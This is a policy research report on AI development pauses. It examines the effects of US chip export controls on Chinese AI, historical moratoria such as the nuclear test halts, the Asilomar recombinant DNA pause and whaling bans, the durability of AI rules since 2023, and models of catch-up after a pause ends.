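ronbodkin changed one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model. Researchers have to judge whether a better test score reflects a real improvement, and he expects AI to get better at this much more slowly than the group does. In his version, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That shift of 20 months is longer than any delay in the table. If he is right, a waiting period starting in 2027 would do less at first, because AI would contribute less to research. But SB 27's independent checks would begin four months before the milestone, in time to affect at least the last stretch of work.

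## What chip export controls have done to Chinese AI

The estimates of delay so far come mostly from models that forecasters have not been able to check against a real restriction. The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when the United States started trying to keep its best AI chips out of China. Chinese developers have since had far less compute than their American rivals, but their best models have trailed by only seven or eight months on average.

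### Rules and workarounds

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the controls many times. Nvidia twice designed new chips to fit within the limits, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Date | What the US did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100 and other chips that combined high speed with fast connections | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same speed |
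| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sold China the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's speed but was good at inference |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | Chinese companies had more reason to buy smuggled chips |
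| January 2026 | Began to consider exports of the H200 case by case | Orders waited for approval |
| May 2026 | Told exporters that they needed licenses to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for overseas data centers that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Suppliers halted some shipments to Southeast Asia |

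Chinese companies therefore never faced a complete cutoff. Quartz (2026) reported that the opening for their foreign subsidiaries appeared when the US government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) issued guidance on those subsidiaries about a year later.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure China's lag in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

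The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher.

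How far behind V4 appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones. V4 scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96 percent, but only 44 percent on a private software test where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI's figure is nearly the same.

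This also explains why other reports in 2026 described the two countries as almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6 percent gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. When most models do well on a test, a gap of a few percent can still mean many months of progress.

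The gap seems to have widened since then. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the Artificial Analysis index, reports that the best Chinese model trailed by 4 points in January and by 18 on December 8. Harder tests introduced in late October explain part of the change. But the gap also grew on those tests alone, from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, because the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

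A month is too short to establish a trend, especially when a single release can move the top score by several points. The November rule is also an unlikely cause, because it had been in force for less than three weeks.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a Chinese developer that stays eight months behind trails by twice as much progress as before.

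### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A later count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese production, puts China's share of the compute added since 2022 at about 10 percent and the US share at 72 percent.

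ChinaTalk tried to count all of China's AI compute and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. Another ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got almost the same number, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

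The first estimate divides China's compute by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the first controls | 63,000 | 2% |
| Bought legally afterward | 400,000 | 14% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

### Why the gap is not wider

The A800 and H800 explain more of China's position in AI today than the chips it bought before the controls, which explain very little. In the year before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, China acquired about 155,000 H100-equivalents of them, more than twice as much computing power as it had bought before the controls.

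Smuggling may have brought in as much compute as legal purchases, or more. ChinaTalk estimates that about 190,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. Epoch AI's central estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 through 2025, or about a third of the compute it attributes to China. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

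Chip smuggling probably continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It identifies at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone. Some of the servers in these trade records contain ordinary processors, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest that many contain AI chips. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so large clusters of them may be hard to keep running.

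Rented chips are probably the largest source and certainly the least well measured. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that the delay mattered little and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's practice supports the reader's view. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*.

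Chinese manufacturers have not filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Experts told AFP that tighter controls give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). But after four years of controls, China's supply is still nowhere near Nvidia's, which is encouraging for people who want to control AI through the chip supply.

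The shortage of chips should have put Chinese developers further behind than they are. If progress depended only on compute, and compute normally grew four- to fivefold a year, a company with 3.5 times less compute than its rival (Parrack's estimate for leading labs) would trail by 9 to 11 months. DeepSeek may have far less compute than that. Huxiu cites a calculation that OpenAI has over 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which would put DeepSeek more than two years behind, but in CAISI's tests it trailed by about eight months.

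Better methods make up part of the difference. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in training and scored 139 in January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, another leading Chinese model, used only 5 percent more and scored 145 that November. Over the same ten months, American models rose from about 141 (OpenAI's o3-mini) to 154 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). Chinese models therefore gained roughly half as many points with almost no increase in training compute. Each score has a margin of error of two points or more, so the comparison is rough.

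Half speed is faster than growth models predict under a complete freeze on compute, but these companies could still get more chips for experiments and learn from American models. Nobody knows how much of the six-point gain came from distillation. The importance of distillation became clearer in November 2026, when a source told Reuters that better safeguards at American companies had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

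### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19 targets the rented chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
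- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across one data center or several linked ones.
- Data centers that already supply this much must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license for advanced chips, though American companies there are exempt.

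An H100 has a total processing performance of roughly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 750 of them could repeat Kimi K2 Thinking's training run in about two months. They would need almost three years for a run the size of GPT-5's, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough compute to train a model like its best of 2025, but it would struggle to train a much larger one.

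Moonshot is especially exposed to the loss of overseas compute. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to double, from six months to a year or longer, if it loses that compute entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind each year. But it may improve each model more when it has longer between releases, so the slowdown could be smaller.

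The forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Still, there are some early signs that the rule is having an effect. Moonshot canceled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). The Business Times adds that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad.

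### Followers and leaders

The Chinese case is good evidence that a country following a leader while short of chips can stay within a year of the frontier for several years, even with a tenth of the world's compute. This gives reason to doubt that chip controls alone would let the US slow down for long. The case also suggests that a government whose controls are incomplete may need years to find and close the main gaps.

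China's experience is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI would advance under a worldwide limit. If every country stopped scaling at once, nobody would have a more advanced model to copy, so progress could be slower than China's has been. Chinese companies also kept adding chips under the export controls, while a strict treaty would stop or reverse that growth.

Enforcement would also be different under a treaty that China supported. China's government did not agree to the American controls and had no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty, Chinese officials could inspect data centers and prosecute smugglers, which might make evasion much harder. Past smuggling is a better guide to what would happen if China stayed outside an agreement.

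The lag of seven or eight months doesn't measure how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But if China had been able to buy chips freely, it might have caught up or taken the lead, in which case the controls delayed Chinese AI by at least the present gap.

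If Chinese models fall further behind after the loss of overseas compute in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling how much of the change is due to chips. American companies have tightened their safeguards against distillation at almost the same time, which could also widen the gap.

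## What became of earlier moratoria and AI rules

The American chip controls have lasted more than four years and survived a change of president. Older laws and moratoria have longer records, so they are a better test of the prediction that governments would abandon an AI restriction under early pressure, and of the opposite prediction that they would keep it out of inertia.

### Laws that barely passed

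The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policies last by comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to a vote since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A simple count of surviving laws would mislead, because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive. Luck largely decides close votes, so the policies that narrowly passed should be much like those that narrowly failed, except that they became law. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

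A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. Many of the losers later became law, mostly in the first few decades, after which the gap stopped closing. Smaller samples of laws from Congress, state legislatures and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then falls, so few people try to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters came to like the policies more, or that the policies created their own supporters. Many laws therefore remain in force for reasons that have little to do with what voters currently want.

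If measures that narrowly won referendums disappeared at a steady rate, about 98 percent of them would last at least ten years. One member of the Plan A team gives an international slowdown a 50 percent chance of getting through ten years in good order. That implies a failure rate of nearly 7 percent a year, about 30 times the rate for the referendum measures.

An AI restriction would probably fall somewhere between the two. In the referendum data, the size of a policy's effects made no difference to whether it lasted, whether Freitas-Groff judged the size himself or used official forecasts of the cost to the state. Policies that received more news coverage or directly affected more people were less likely to last. The difference was modest, but few of the referendums can have attracted as much attention as a halt to AI would.

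Policies that legislators can adjust by degree also proved less durable. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and the pattern was similar for taxes. A compute cap can be adjusted in this way, so companies could ask for a higher one without having to win a repeal. A US restriction that China did not share might also let a hostile power pull ahead, a risk that American states do not face from the laws their voters pass.

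A law can also stay in force after it no longer has any practical effect. When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing a referendum grew. He suggests that technology may limit the impact of such laws more than politics does. The same would apply to a fixed compute limit if methods kept improving.

### Laws with an end date

Unlike most laws, a fixed-length pause expires unless it is renewed. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most temporary laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had expired, although legal scholars have tended to assume that governments nearly always renew such laws. Temporary laws rose from 3.5 percent of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth.

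Experiments give more support to the fear that temporary rules become permanent. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 Jewish Israelis in 2016 and asked whether the law should let the security service use physical force when it interrogates terrorism suspects. Approval was 59 percent among people who read that this would be a new policy, and 75 percent among those who read that it was already in force and about to expire.

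It made no difference whether the policy had existed for six months or five years. Respondents were about as willing to make an existing policy permanent (73 percent) as to extend it for a limited time (77 percent). If people felt the same way about AI, a six-month pause could gain as much support from being in place as a much longer one.

Calling a new policy temporary did not make it noticeably more popular when respondents saw only one option. When they could choose among three, 44 percent chose a temporary policy, 18 percent a permanent one and 39 percent no policy. Most people who chose a temporary policy took the shortest on offer. Only 13 percent chose one year when six months was also available, but 33 percent did when one year was the shortest option. Whoever drafts the options for an AI pause may therefore have a lot of influence over its length.

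An end date wins over some people who would have rejected a permanent rule, and once the rule exists, people's preference for the status quo helps to keep it. Legal scholars call this combined danger the sunset paradox. In two of the experiments, about one in nine of those who first rejected the policy accepted a shorter version, a shift that could decide a close vote.

The Knesset's record and the experiments are compatible. Every respondent in the experiments had to decide on renewal, whereas a temporary law in a real parliament expires if nobody proposes renewing it. Many temporary laws also deal with problems that go away. Restrictions that people adopt out of fear may last longer. Motsenok and colleagues cite case studies in which governments repeatedly extended temporary counterterrorism laws without much debate, and usually dropped them only when the political situation changed.

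The experiments differed greatly from an AI pause. The respondents were members of the public, and nobody was losing money while the policy stayed in force. Some respondents may have assumed that an existing policy must have worked, whereas an AI pause would have rich opponents arguing from the first day that it had failed.

### Two halts to nuclear testing

The United States has halted its nuclear tests twice. The first halt began as a one-year promise and lasted 34 months, while the second was initially set for nine months and has lasted 34 years.

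Open-air nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a tentative estimate that the fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the US. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop US tests for a year from the start of three-way talks on a permanent ban, if the Soviet Union and Britain would stop too. All three countries rushed through a last series of tests before the talks began on October 31, and Eisenhower complained soon afterward that the Soviet Union was still testing.

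The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission disliked the halt to nuclear testing, mostly because it held up research on compact weapons. Eisenhower overruled them in 1959 and extended it by two months, as *Time* reported. That December, he let the promise not to test expire, saying the US was free to resume testing but would announce it first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959).

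The three countries nevertheless went another 20 months without testing, because none of them wanted the blame for starting again. Eisenhower had worried since 1954 that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But military leaders on both sides kept pressing for tests, and on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The US followed within about two weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

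Inspection was the main obstacle to turning the halt into a treaty. In 1958 a conference of scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. New American data, which turned out to be wrong, then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and this made the talks more difficult. By the end of 1962 the US wanted eight to ten inspections a year, though President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

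The 1958 moratorium covered all nuclear tests and collapsed in 1961. Two years later, the same governments signed a treaty permanently banning tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect without inspectors. Underground tests remained legal, and the governments used them to continue developing weapons. Barnett is therefore only partly right to count the moratorium among those that turned into indefinite bans. An AI agreement could shrink in the same way, covering large training runs but not research into better methods.

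The second halt to nuclear testing began in Congress. In 1992, the Senate voted 68 to 26, against President George H. W. Bush's wishes, to suspend tests for nine months and end them after 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush signed a law with what the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as a "temporary" moratorium. President Clinton extended it by 15 months in 1993. He acknowledged that more tests would have some benefits but thought they would cause other countries to resume testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*.

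The US has not tested a nuclear weapon since. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 and has 188 signatories, but it is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the US, have not done so. The halt therefore depends on habit, public opinion and the expectation that other countries will also hold back.

The nuclear test ban also shows how a restriction can come under threat after decades. In 2026, the US accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that the monitoring data are inconclusive and that nobody can demand a short-notice inspection until the treaty is in force. The association campaigns for the ban, but the problem it describes is real. Carlsmith expects similar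 trouble with AI, where a government could leave an agreement over suspicions that nobody could confirm or dismiss.

The second halt had some advantages over the first. Other nuclear powers were also holding back from testing, and the Cold War had ended. The US had carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it had less to learn from another test than a rival did. By contrast, a leading AI developer's next model could be worth far more than its last one.

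### Two pauses in biology

The best example of a pause that ended as planned comes from biology. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until an international conference could assess the dangers. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

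The pause covered only two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Researchers were not to give bacteria resistance genes that they did not already have, or to attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Scientists could continue most other work in genetics.

The conference met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. *Trust in Science* explains that the participants lifted part of the ban. They proposed stricter containment for riskier experiments instead of a general halt. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, took its own action in June 1976, according to a National Academies timeline.

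The organizers of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments chose a condition for ending it that they could meet. They had to hold a meeting and agree on laboratory precautions, but they did not have to prove that recombinant DNA was safe. The scientists whose work was paused also wrote the rules, so they had a strong reason to finish quickly. AI companies would have the same reason, but the public may trust them less to judge their own work. The scientists also had much less money at stake, since Genentech, the first large company built on recombinant DNA, did not yet exist.

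The other pause lasted longer, at 38 months. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It set no end date and said only that it needed time to develop a policy. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a procedure for reviewing each proposal.

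Barnett lists this among the moratoria that governments quickly lifted. It lasted 38 months, which is short compared with the ban on whaling, but a halt to frontier AI of that length would be longer than most of the delays forecasters expect from current proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, partly because many people suspected that laboratory research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

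### Whales, crops and reactors

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised a full assessment of whale numbers by 1990 and would then consider other limits. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but has never used it to allow commercial whaling again.

The voting rules help to explain why. The commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its limits. Supporters of the ban won that majority in 1982, and supporters of whaling have not won it since. Most members had no whaling industry left to protect, and the few that still had one found ways around the ban. Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan resumed after leaving the commission in 2019. The ban has still greatly reduced the number of whales killed, but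 it has lasted partly because the countries most opposed to it could avoid it.

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Research was still legal, and the government paid for a large program to study the crops' risks and benefits. The program concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no special danger to health or the environment. Parliament has nevertheless extended the moratorium repeatedly, most recently to 2030.

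Of these cases, the Swiss ban on genetically modified crops gives the most reason to doubt that a pause will end when the evidence comes in. The law had an end date, so its supporters had to win a new vote to extend it each time. Researchers answered the safety question, but that made little difference. However, the ban cost Switzerland little, because most shoppers did not want the crops, farmers could sell their produce as free of genetic modification, and the companies that lost business were mostly foreign.

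Germany's nuclear moratorium became permanent the fastest. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a recent extension of German reactors' lives and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. That summer parliament voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The last three ran a few months longer because of an energy crisis and closed in April 2023.

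The three-month halt was only one cause of this. Germany already had a phase-out law from 2002, which Merkel's government had weakened only in autumn 2010. A large anti-nuclear movement had campaigned for decades, and the Greens won a state election two weeks after the moratorium began. The accident returned the country to its earlier plan to phase out nuclear power. Power companies lost the future income from their plants, and the government later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

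### Why some lapsed and others lasted

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | What ended or extended it | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year | 34 months | A rival resumed testing | Armed forces and weapons laboratories |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference met | 7 months, then gradual easing | Scientists agreed on precautions | The scientists themselves |
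| Commercial whaling, from 1985–86 | Review by 1990 | About 40 years so far | Its opponents lacked a three-quarters majority | Whalers in a few countries |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months, with a later end to all tests | 34 years so far | Other powers also held back | Weapons laboratories |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | 5 years | 21 years so far | Parliament renewed it repeatedly | Seed companies and some farmers |
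| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | 38 months | The government introduced case-by-case review | A small number of laboratories |
| German reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | Parliament passed a phase-out | Power companies and their customers |

The two biology pauses ended because someone was responsible for writing rules to replace them and had a strong interest in doing so. Neither pause required proof of safety. This suggests that an AI pause would be more likely to end on time if the law named who had to write the next rules and described a standard that developers could realistically meet.

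In the cases that lasted, the country could do without the technology. Germany bought or generated other power, Swiss farmers grew ordinary crops, and most countries had already stopped whaling. American weapons laboratories could study their existing bombs without exploding them. Supporters of an AI restriction would argue that people could also live well with the AI of 2026, particularly if companies could keep selling it. But no country in the table gave up a technology as valuable as Barnett expects advanced AI to be. The one halt that ended in a race was between two hostile powers that each feared falling behind.

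Three earlier moratoria lasted past their original end dates. Switzerland renewed its law instead of letting it expire, the US kept observing its nine-month moratorium for decades after it ended, and the 1958 test moratorium continued for 20 months after its formal end. In each case, the first government to abandon restraint would have had to justify itself to a hostile public. An AI company that resumed training on the first legal day would have less to justify, because its investors would expect it to resume and the date would have been set publicly in advance by law.

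Public fear was strong in most of the cases where restrictions lasted, and it persisted without new disasters. This supports Barnett's first route to an indefinite pause, in which people come to fear AI as a whole. Rich companies cannot always prevent such a ban. The German power companies failed to, but their opponents had spent more than 30 years building a movement and a political party, and the movement against advanced AI is much younger.

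Four of the seven halts have lasted more than ten years, but this does not mean that an AI pause would have a 57 percent chance of doing so. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. They are not a random sample, because people are more likely to remember a temporary ban that surprisingly became permanent than the many that ended quietly, as most of the Knesset's temporary laws did. The table also leaves out every moratorium that campaigners sought but never got, such as the AI pause they called for in 2023.

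### AI rules since 2023

No government has yet halted frontier AI development, so the record covers only milder rules. Although that record is very short, several of the most prominent rules are already no longer in force.

| Rule or promise | Started | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | January 2025 | The administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
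| Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | The administration agreed to allow sales again in July 2025 |
| Refusal to sell China the more powerful H200 | Under rules from 2022 and 2023 | Officials began to consider sales case by case in January 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | They took effect on schedule |
| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | Originally due in August 2026 | The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 |
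| Anthropic's promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind | September 2023 | The company loosened it in February 2026 |

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results, but it did not limit what they could build. Trump fulfilled a campaign promise by cancelling it on his first day in office. Freitas-Groff cites research which found that presidents seldom repeal executive orders, even less often than voters and legislators repeal the policies in his own study. The AI order's quick repeal was therefore unusual, and it fits his finding that policies are less likely to last when they attract attention.

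The Diffusion Rule did not even last that long. It would have sorted countries into groups with different access to American chips. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, and most of it had not yet taken effect when the new administration abandoned it. A new government can easily drop a rule that nobody has started to follow, because no company has spent money complying with it, no official has built a career on enforcing it, and the companies that dislike it are still campaigning.

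The halt to H20 sales shows how quickly a single company can get a decision reversed. Nvidia estimated in April 2025 that the halt would cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and canceled commitments. Its chief executive lobbied the president in person, and by July the government had reversed the halt. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. In December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and asked for 25 percent. Taking a share of the revenue gives the government a new reason not to ban the sales again.

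The core of the October 2022 chip controls is still in force under a president who dismantled much of his predecessor's AI policy, and his administration extended the controls to rented chips in November 2026. Security officials and many members of Congress from both parties want to keep the best chips from China, and the controls do no obvious harm to American voters. Restrictions on a rival seem much easier to sustain than restrictions on the country's own companies, so the survival of the chip controls is weak evidence that Congress would stick to a domestic compute cap.

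The European Union's AI Act has been more stable. It became law in August 2024, and its obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, even though large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year delay. But nine months before the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the case, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules for frontier models mostly require documentation, testing and security, so they have not yet had to survive the kind of losses that a cap or a pause would cause.

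American state laws have also been hard to remove. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. California's frontier AI law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, still took effect a few weeks later. Legislatures have generally been slower than presidents both to adopt AI rules and to drop them, which is a reason to expect a law to last longer than an emergency order.

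Italy came closest to a government pause on a leading AI product. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority made demands about privacy and age checks, and OpenAI met enough of them for the service to return after four weeks. As with recombinant DNA, the pause was short because its conditions were clear and achievable, and because the affected company could end it by acting on them. A regulator who demanded evidence that a model had no hidden goals could not expect a company to comply so quickly.

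Companies' own promises have been the least reliable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge its own models. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

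Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause for safety regardless of what its competitors did. The company argued, much as Alexander had, that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The promise had lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic dropped it as the company came closer to having to act on it.

Promises to stop have also poorly predicted which companies slow down. OpenAI had promised to halt at a "critical" level of capability but still planned to release Astra soon. Anthropic dropped its own promise, then postponed its next training run nine months later.

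## Whether progress catches up after a pause ends

How long a pause delays AI depends partly on how fast developers move after it ends. Nobody has halted and restarted frontier development, so forecasters begin with simple models. Zach Stein-Perlman described two for AI Impacts. In the catch-up model, capabilities soon return to the path they would have followed without the pause. In the resume model, developers pick up where they stopped and progress at the old rate, so every later capability is delayed by the full length of the pause. Stein-Perlman thought the actual outcome would fall between the two but did not know where.

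### A three-year pause under each model

Suppose governments halt development from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. If developers can catch up fully and need a year to do it, they make four years' worth of progress in 2030, the three years they missed plus the one they would have made anyway. In a case halfway between the models, they recover only half of what they missed, so they make two and a half years' worth of progress in 2030 and then return to the old rate.

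| | Resume | Halfway | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress in 2030, compared with the old rate | The same | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Delay to a capability due at the start of 2028 | 3 years | 2.4 years | 2.25 years |
| Delay to a capability due at the start of 2030 | 3 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Delay to a capability due at the start of 2033 | 3 years | 1.5 years | None |

Even with full catch-up, the pause delays only the capabilities that were close when it began. It also leaves less time to prepare for any capabilities that arrive in 2030. The last year's worth of work before a dangerous system would take 12 months in the resume model, about five months in the halfway case and three months in the catch-up model.

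In the resume model, a company that pauses alone also loses a month of its lead for every month it stops. In the catch-up model, it soon returns to where it would have been, so it keeps most of its lead unless a rival does something decisive in the meantime. Critics of a fixed-length pause warn both that it would cause a sudden jump and that careful developers would lose their lead. Both could happen to some degree, but a bigger jump should mean a smaller loss of lead.

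### Three kinds of overhang

The unused capacity that makes a jump possible can come from three places.

If factories keep making chips during a pause, developers will have more and better chips when it ends. ronbodkin assumes that compute grows 2.8-fold a year, which would give a developer about 22 times as much after three years.

If AI methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent years, they would be 43 times as efficient after three years. If the same progress took four times as long, they would be only 2.6 times as efficient. A ban on only large training runs would leave most research untouched, so the gain could be close to 43-fold. Banning experiments too would bring it much closer to 2.6-fold.

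Under a cap on capabilities research, a company keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers or run safety research, then move them back when the cap ends. If the cap limits capabilities research to 15 percent of a developer's compute, and the share returns to 64 percent afterward, the developer has about 4.3 times as much compute for that research on the first day (64 ÷ 15). The ratio is the same whether the cap lasted six months or six years, because it depends only on the two shares.

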